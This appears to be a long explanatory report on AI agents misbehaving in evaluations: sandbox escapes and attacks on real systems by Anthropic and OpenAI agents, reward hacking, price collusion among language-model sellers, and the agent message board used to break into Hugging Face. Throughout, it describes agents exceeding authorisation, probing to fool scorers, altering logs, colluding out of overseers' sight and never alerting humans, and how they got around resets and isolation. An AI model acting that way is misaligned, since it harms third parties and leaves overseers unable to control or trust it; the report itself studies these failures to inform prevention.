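Models also respond very differently when they cannot finish a task within their limits. Anthropic tested several on coding and data tasks, unrelated to hacking, that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. An impossible task may explain why an agent looks for another way, but a well-behaved agent can report that it failed.

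### Missing instructions

Neither organisation had told the agents what was off limits. Anthropic's prompts made a false statement about the environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The recommended wording still applies if a model finds a working connection.

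Experiments on the Opus 4.7 run suggest that a clear prohibition would have made a large difference. The researchers edited the transcript, re-ran the model from that point and counted how often it took any action against the real company's site, including just reading its pages:

| Change to the transcript | Replays with action against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
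| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The registration record had almost no effect because the model already took the company to be real. Its mistake was about its own authorisation. When researchers asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. In the replays, the model raised the question of authorisation unprompted in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time. Its written justification inferred authorisation from the fact that the site was reachable from the exercise and had the right name.

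The effect of an instruction on Mythos 5 soon weakened. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work came after it. Lemkin's freeze on changes failed in a similar way, although nobody has run such an experiment on that conversation. Operators should state the limits of a task, but an agent working for many hours may not keep to them.

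### Belief that the target was fictional

An agent that attacks a real company it believes is fictional has made a factual mistake. Capture-the-flag exercises make this mistake more likely because they are designed to include realistic details, and the prompts in Anthropic's tests described a simulation. In July, Anthropic gave this kind of mistake as its main explanation.

Its later experiments on Mythos 5 weakened that explanation. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each result from the PyPI run separately, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled only about 1% of incoming evidence as real. The model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it mostly explained it away or ignored it.

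The researchers then added signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. This suggests that the belief was not driving the behaviour. The model gave up its original plan only when the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

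During the GitHub incident, the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test for AISI with simulated people. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, although Mythos 5's were particularly bad.

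None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and their attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence. A mistaken belief that the target wasn't real hardly explains what Opus 4.7 did, since that model wrote that its target was real. It better explains what the research model did, since that model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. In replays, the research model backed off every time researchers inserted the right answer into its reasoning.

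### A trained tendency to persist

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. If a flawed training task also rewards cheating, the model can learn to cheat, a problem known as reward hacking. It may then learn more generally to complete tasks by whatever means work.

Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 of its own flawed exercises. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved nearly as badly. This shows that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5.

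The company's search for a cause in Mythos 5 itself was inconclusive. Its researchers looked for biased reasoning, in which the model justified bypassing a limit it had recognised. They found mild forms in about 2% to 3% of training episodes. If training had been rewarding this reasoning, the rate should have risen over time, but it did not.

A decision by Anthropic probably contributed. The company had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task, and another without them. Staff found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version, which it now considers a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these exercises scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released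 model. Users want an agent that keeps going when something fails, so developers have a commercial reason to encourage the persistence that caused trouble here.

Persistence explains more of the pattern than the other possible explanations do, including why reminders wear off and why evidence that the situation was real changed what the model said but not what it did. But it is also the vaguest explanation, and almost all the evidence comes from a company investigating its own product.

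Outside checks are under way. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also planned a METR review. Neither review appears to have published findings yet. In October, METR published a short assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it was based only on the company's risk report, not on an investigation of the incidents.

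### Why these counts are not rates

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in AISI's tests, or about 21%, went beyond the exercise. The second rate is some 5,000 times the first, and neither is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

BTW Media argues that 141,006 is the number of runs reviewed and should not be used to calculate a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, task, configuration and date. The count of six was also incomplete because the search missed a set of transcripts. AISI's figure comes from testing one model on hard and sometimes faulty challenges. The model was instructed to attack and had an open connection and no filters. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the classifiers on its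 released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

Later tests produced higher figures, which need to be interpreted just as carefully. When Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag problem in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The software running these tests was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the newer models did harm, they had correctly written that the environment was fake. They may therefore behave better because of their training, or because they are better at noticing tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

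The agents in Anthropic's incidents had to reach real systems and pick up credentials during the tests. In ordinary use, a company's coding agent may have real credentials from the start, as Replit's did, and can destroy data without breaking into anything. To estimate how often that happens, researchers would need to count the tasks such agents complete without trouble as well as the ones that go wrong.

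## What counts as collusion between agents, and how it is measured

In AISI's tests, the agent that offered on GitHub to work with others did so without permission, and later agents used what it left behind. It is less clear whether this was collusion, since anyone could read the messages. Researchers use the word for several kinds of behaviour, some much more worrying than others.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to work together. In conflict, agents fail to work together because their goals differ. In collusion, agents work together when their cooperation is unwanted. Training agents to cooperate better could therefore reduce miscoordination and conflict while making collusion easier.

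*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, calls cooperation between agents undesirable when it undermines beneficial competition or harms those outside the group. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as "covert or coordinated cooperation" that harms competitors, consumers or society, so the term can cover open agreements as well as covert ones.

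### Four kinds of behaviour and the tests for them

The support assistant and the billing agent could end up acting together in four ways:

- Sanctioned cooperation: the assistant requests a refund, and the billing agent checks and pays it, as the company intended.
- Parallel behaviour without communication: both agents grow lenient about doubtful refunds because the company rewards each of them for speed.
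- Open but unsanctioned coordination: the agents agree, in messages that staff can read, to skip the checks on small refunds.
- Concealed coordination: the agents make the same agreement but keep it out of the messages that staff review.

Four tests help to tell these apart.

| | Communication | Mutual dependence | Concealment | Harm to a third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned cooperation | Yes | Yes | No | Not usually |
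| Parallel behaviour | No | Possible | No | Possible |
| Open but unsanctioned coordination | Yes | Yes | No | Possible |
| Concealed coordination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |

The tests can't always separate sanctioned cooperation from open but unsanctioned coordination, because that requires knowing what the operator approved. The GitHub messages were open but unsanctioned, and the message board that agents built in the Hugging Face incident was also unsanctioned.

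The least obvious test for collusion is mutual dependence, which means that each agent's behaviour depends on the other's. Two shops that both raise the price of umbrellas when it rains are each responding to the weather. But if each shop keeps its price high because it expects the other to respond to any price cut by cutting its own, their prices depend on each other, even if the owners never speak. Researchers can check for this in software agents by changing one agent's behaviour and observing whether the other's changes.

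An agreement written plainly in a log is not concealed, even if the operator never reads it, but it may do as much damage as a concealed one. Researchers have studied hidden messages between language models.

None of these tests requires knowing what the agents intended. That is useful, because *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* argues that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense.

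Harm is harder to establish, because doing so requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the coordination. Economists can make that comparison precisely in a simple simulated market, which is why so much of the evidence on collusion between agents concerns prices.

### The profit-gain index

In the standard experiment, a few sellers offer similar products and each sets a price in every round. Researchers know the formula for customer demand, so they can calculate two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would choose. The profit-gain index places the observed profit between the two:

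(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose the sellers would earn 100 under competition and 150 under a monopoly, and they actually earn 135. The index is (135 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.7, so they have captured 70% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring.

An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. A negative value is ambiguous because profits fall below the competitive level both when prices are very low and when they are so high that customers stop buying (Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). The index measures only the outcome, so it does not show whether the sellers communicated or responded to each other.

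High prices are hard to sustain without mutual restraint, because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. In Lee's market of four sellers, each earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price and 0.08 at the competitive price. If one seller undercuts while the others keep the monopoly price, it can earn 0.34, and the others drop to 0.08 each. The usual explanation for why sellers hold back is that they fear retaliation.

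Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) found that very simple programs can learn to retaliate. The researchers ran two sellers in such a market with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. The programs could not communicate, yet their prices settled above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished the cut, and later both returned to the high price. The sellers never made an agreement, which is what competition law generally looks for.

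Other economists dispute how much such results show. Lee cites work finding that prices can stay high simply because the programs have not explored enough and may never discover that undercutting competitors is profitable. That would be a failure to learn rather than coordination, even if the index were the same. Q-learning also needs long, costly training and is easy for competitors to exploit, so businesses had little reason to adopt it.

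### Language models that set prices

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano's market. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds, along with its notes to itself. Each was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program, and the agents could not send messages.

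The researchers compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times for 300 rounds. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices and profits above the competitive level, but the instructions that stressed profitability led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. With the instructions that mentioned undercutting, average profit was 28.6, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, which gives an index of about 0.55.

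Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' prices depended on each other. An agent tended to charge less after its competitor had charged less, but the link was weak. For every ten-cent drop in the competitor's price, the agent's price fell by about one cent under the profitability wording and a fifth of a cent under the other. They also rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. This is better evidence than the agents' explanations alone, because it shows that an agent's notes about its competitor affected the price it charged.

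In February 2026, the researchers repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profitability wording, and found the same pattern. Average profit was 27.19, which gives an index of 0.43. The median profit gives an index of 0.60.

Lee's October 2026 experiment added more sellers and more companies' models. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds without communication, 20 times over. When all four sellers used the same model, the share of the extra monopoly profit they captured varied widely:

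| Model | Share of extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano scored nothing because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, so its result doesn't mean customers paid less. The models tested were each company's cheapest, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and stronger models might behave differently.

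Lee found no significant difference in collusion, on average, between markets where sellers used different models and markets where they all used the same one. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest prices, but Claude and DeepSeek earned more by charging slightly less, so the seller that pushes prices up may not benefit most.

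### Simulated vending businesses

Agents in real markets can often do more than set prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on business tasks, built the benchmark *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

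*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a July 2026 vending-machine test that included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models wrote under human names but knew that their competitors were also models. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report the matter to management. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to management and asked for a penalty, but management never intervened.

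This was an agreement on price, and each agent was responding to the others. It was poorly concealed, since Sol complained to management about a breach of its own scheme, and it did not last. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across the test's runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Counting agreements would therefore overstate the harm to customers. The benchmark scores agents by bank balance, which does not show how much more customers paid than they would have under competition.

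Results also differ between groups of models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 as the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. But Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) found no collusion in four Arena games, although all three models deceived their suppliers. Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped colluding.

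### Colosseum: collusion within a team

The profit-gain index works only where agents are supposed to compete. Many companies will instead run agents as a team, and some members may favour each other at the team's expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this with simulated office tasks, such as dividing up software jobs, moving patients and supplies between hospitals, and scheduling meetings.

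Each task has a formula that scores the whole team's choices, so the researchers can compare the team's score with the best it could get by cooperating. The shortfall is called regret. If the best possible score is 100 and the team gets 85, its regret is 15.

A shortfall may only mean that the agents were incompetent, so the researchers also calculate who gained. For each agent, they calculate how much more it could have earned if it alone had changed its choice. They average this figure separately for the suspected colluders and the other agents, then subtract the colluders' average from the others'. If the others each missed out on 6 points and the colluders each missed out on 2, the colluders' advantage is 4 points.

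A language model reads the agents' messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, its ratings agreed with a human consensus about as well as an individual human rater's did.

Nakamura and colleagues use both measures to separate agents that talk about colluding from agents that do it. Some do both. Others plan to favour each other but then choose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In one test, two Kimi K2 agents instructed to collude gained little even when they could choose before everyone else, and they did not take the better options available. Agents can also gain an advantage without writing anything that the rating model recognises as collusion.

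The main experiment tested 19 models. In the control runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In a second set, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, but no hint that they should use it to collude. In a third set, the researchers told the pair to maximise their combined reward.

| Change from the control runs | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
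| Pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Eleven out of 19 is weak evidence that most models collude without encouragement, because a fair coin would land heads at least 11 times in 19 about a third of the time. The researchers' statistical test found no reliable gain in advantage from the private channel alone, with an average rise of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The rating of the messages did rise reliably, by 0.51 points.

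Half a point is a small change on a scale where a score of 2 can still be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent claims a high-priority job, suggests others for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, which most managers would consider good teamwork.

There is some evidence of a real effect in one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Across 50 sets of paired runs, it gained an average advantage of 2.18 from the private channel, though the interval ran from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because they chose this model after it had already shown a large effect.

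The experiment also can't separate the effects of secrecy from those of an extra chance to talk, because a private channel gives two agents both. The researchers knew which agents to examine, whereas a company looking for collusion among fifty agents would have to find the group first.

### Whether the experiments invite collusion

Critics can object that these scenarios lead models into colluding. Andon Labs tells its models to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, gives them their competitors' email addresses, and provides a management that never steps in. A model might treat this as a game in which price-fixing is allowed.

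Some models recognise that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Claude Fable 5.2 recalling details of the benchmark's published paper and suspecting that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up. Recognising the test can also make a model look better behaved than it is. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model turned down a price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules", apparently because it feared a penalty in the simulation, so it might not refuse where it expected no penalty. Operators also cannot assume that a model willing to collude in a game would stop in a real business, since Mythos 5 attacked real developers while treating them as part of an exercise.

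Experiments that change one part of the set-up at a time give the best reply to the objection. Fish and colleagues found that wording affects how high prices go, which partly supports the critics. But prices stayed above the competitive level even when the instructions drew attention to undercutting. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future retaliation less of a deterrent, made almost no difference to prices. Lee gave four models the same instructions and got very different results, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

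A direct ban is an even more useful test, because an instruction not to collude should stop agents that collude only to play along with their instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested a ban in markets where pairs of models chose how much to sell. According to Lee, the ban did not reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside the models did.

Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to favour each other. In half of the runs, a monitor read the pair's private messages and reported any collusion to the whole team. With the monitor, the pair's average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The plan's success therefore depended heavily on privacy, but the experiment can't show whether the agents would have made such a plan on their own.

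Evidence from a real market also makes the pricing results harder to dismiss as an artefact of simulation. A study of German petrol stations, cited by Lee, found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software predates today's language models, so the study supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how often agents built on those models collude.

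## The agents that built a message board and attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, hundreds of agents that should each have been working alone cooperated and broke into Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case of agents coordinating outside a simulation, and OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

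### The first message board

The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access. Their tasks often required extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach an internal instance of Artifactory, a commercial service that fetches and stores software packages. Many sandboxes accessed it with the same credential. An agent could not contact another sandbox, but it could leave something in Artifactory, where agents in other sandboxes might find it.

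The first notes appeared during training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but happened to save a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. The shared credential allowed this, so the agents created the first message board without breaking into anything.

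By May 26, agents were using the service to reach the internet, partly thanks to information on the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

A month later, the same thing was happening in ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a known flaw in real software to capture a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as AISI did for its own tests. On June 26, agents on these tasks gained administrator rights over the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

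The activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the package service late on July 4. OpenAI then discovered that agents had administrator rights, and it took the service offline on July 5. The next day it started a new copy without the old messages and stopped giving new sandboxes the shared credential. It restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet recognised how significant the message board was.

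### The second board and the attack

The repairs held for about a day. Early on July 8 agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they were leaving each other messages in the new copy of the service. Late that evening, an agent with an apparently impossible task asked for help on what became the main board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count almost 1,200 messages from 53 agents in the board's first three hours, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, separately from OpenAI's inquiry.

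On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, the same agent extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server, including credentials for live systems. After another agent confirmed the result, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one program to having administrator rights in several clusters of machines.

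By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They also proposed a change to a private repository, but it never reached the live product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the platform's public models and datasets.

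During the incident, the agents broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and they used it as a base. OpenAI (2026) also disclosed that the agents had used exposed credentials for accounts on four outside services.

Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All the main coordinators were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

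### How OpenAI learned that it was responsible

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. When its staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. It said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model was involved.

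The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a new alert led OpenAI to agents inside its research infrastructure. Some of them ran on another internal model and had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package service. They used these to regain administrator rights. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day.

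On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the discovery as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible.

That was 23 days after the alert of June 27. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the evaluation in June would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because OpenAI paused it in July and the agents started again when it resumed. But the staff who responded in June already knew about the message board, and a fuller investigation then might have led OpenAI to restart the tests under different conditions.

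### How the agents divided the work

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, over 90% joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were a small minority. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that had already found the board and stayed on it, and does not show how an average agent would have behaved.

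About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but in these tests it ran without the public version's filters.

About half the messages shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the founder handed over its notes. The second agent became one of the board's main organisers, sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the second agent.

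Once the attack began, other agents took over as coordinators, including the one that had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. They assigned agents to separate "lanes" of the operation.

The agents also made rules for working together. They named owners for shared files and used "hold" and "veto" messages to stop each other from interfering. When too many messages piled up on the main page, some set up personal mailboxes. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

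These rules worked unevenly. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead because nobody had replied. A third acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent could not have reached. The clearest examples are experiments in which an agent risked its own run so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer could proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, until a fellow agent argued that its own score was already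 lost and that the result would save hundreds of others.

The agents never achieved their main aim during the period under investigation, and some of their joint projects wasted effort. For example, they confidently predicted when their sandboxes would next reset, but they were wrong. The investigators could not determine how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

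### Why the agents attacked and helped each other

Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had concluded from the research paper describing ExploitGym that an automated scorer would also read each agent's trace and reject any flag the agent had not captured in the intended way. OpenAI ran no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected. They attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how it worked.

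Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the attack's busiest hour and tag every reason each one gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
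| Resetting the target machine | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find logs from other agents' earlier attempts at its task. It reasoned that the logs might contain new ideas even if all those attempts had failed. It also reasoned that it had a large budget and could help others.

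Only about a fifth of the agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, but agents were generous in much of their other work. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and very few asked for anything in return. The investigators saw no agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Some agents described their help as altruistic, while others reasoned that it would free a peer to find something useful to everyone. This generosity had limits. The agent that proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew minutes before its own turn because it decided that the danger to its task was too great.

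Obedience may explain some of this better than generosity. One volunteer wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have led them to treat requests on the board as instructions. Testing this was outside the investigation's scope. An agent's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what drives it. When Anthropic changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its target, the model's behaviour did not change.

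Many agents recognised that the attack was not allowed. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged the same limit but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

Ethical objections occasionally stopped individual actions. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a private dataset, using an account it had found in the Modal customer's sandbox. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first complied. The agent that objected used the same name as the one that had posted the Hugging Face credentials.

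No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others thought they had no way to do it but did not look for one. A few treated the message board as the proper authority and reported their concerns there.

### The causes OpenAI found

OpenAI attributes much of the behaviour to tasks that its agents could not solve. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. This fits Anthropic's incidents, in which some agents searched beyond their intended target after it became unreachable.

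A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. That is more than the share that no model has solved, so either the estimate is too high or models have passed some of those tasks in unintended ways.

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning effort. Because OpenAI set these limits, the link is unlikely to arise only because agents with harder tasks chose to work longer. A longer run may make an agent more willing to break rules, or it may give the agent more time to come across the board.

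OpenAI says its agents learned to leave notes during training. Its models learn to work in teams using an official collaboration tool. When that tool was switched off, agents in training in rare cases communicated through improvised channels, and training reinforced the behaviour. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

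The research agents behind the second board had also trained while the first one existed. When OpenAI replaced the package service on July 6, it removed the old messages but could not undo what the model had already learned.

Training had rewarded other kinds of overreach. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular last-updated time, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run.

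These findings make training a plausible cause, and OpenAI had evidence that outsiders lacked. But OpenAI doesn't report training the same model without these rewards to see whether a message board would still emerge. It therefore can't say how much of the behaviour came from training and how much from impossible tasks, long runs and a shared service.

The tests also lacked the instructions that OpenAI gives models in its products. In later experiments, using ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but OpenAI will still have to test its models without some of those protections to find out what they can do.

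### Where the two reports differ

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Its technical report in August still describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. When their AI analysts assigned each of the 100 agents one main motive, about 60% wanted information about the scorer and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records.

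The independent account fits the events of July better. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Still, the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent could learn both how to solve the task and what the scorer accepts from a record of someone else's successful run. Most of the 100 agents mentioned both aims. OpenAI's report also covers May, when agents did search for missing files.

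The reports also differ on how far the agents altered records of their own actions. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations, which appear to have been tests, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The difference matters for prevention because better isolation might have kept these agents away from Hugging Face without making them less willing to go there.

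### Limits of the independent investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI and ended with about 1,300, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They estimate that this final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They could not query the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

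OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13. Almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine the training runs in May, the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's response to the early alerts. OpenAI also did not ask them to find out whether agents had used the board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face. For most of these matters, the public has only OpenAI's account.

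Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in the time they had. The analysis contained mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, it described a disguised malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

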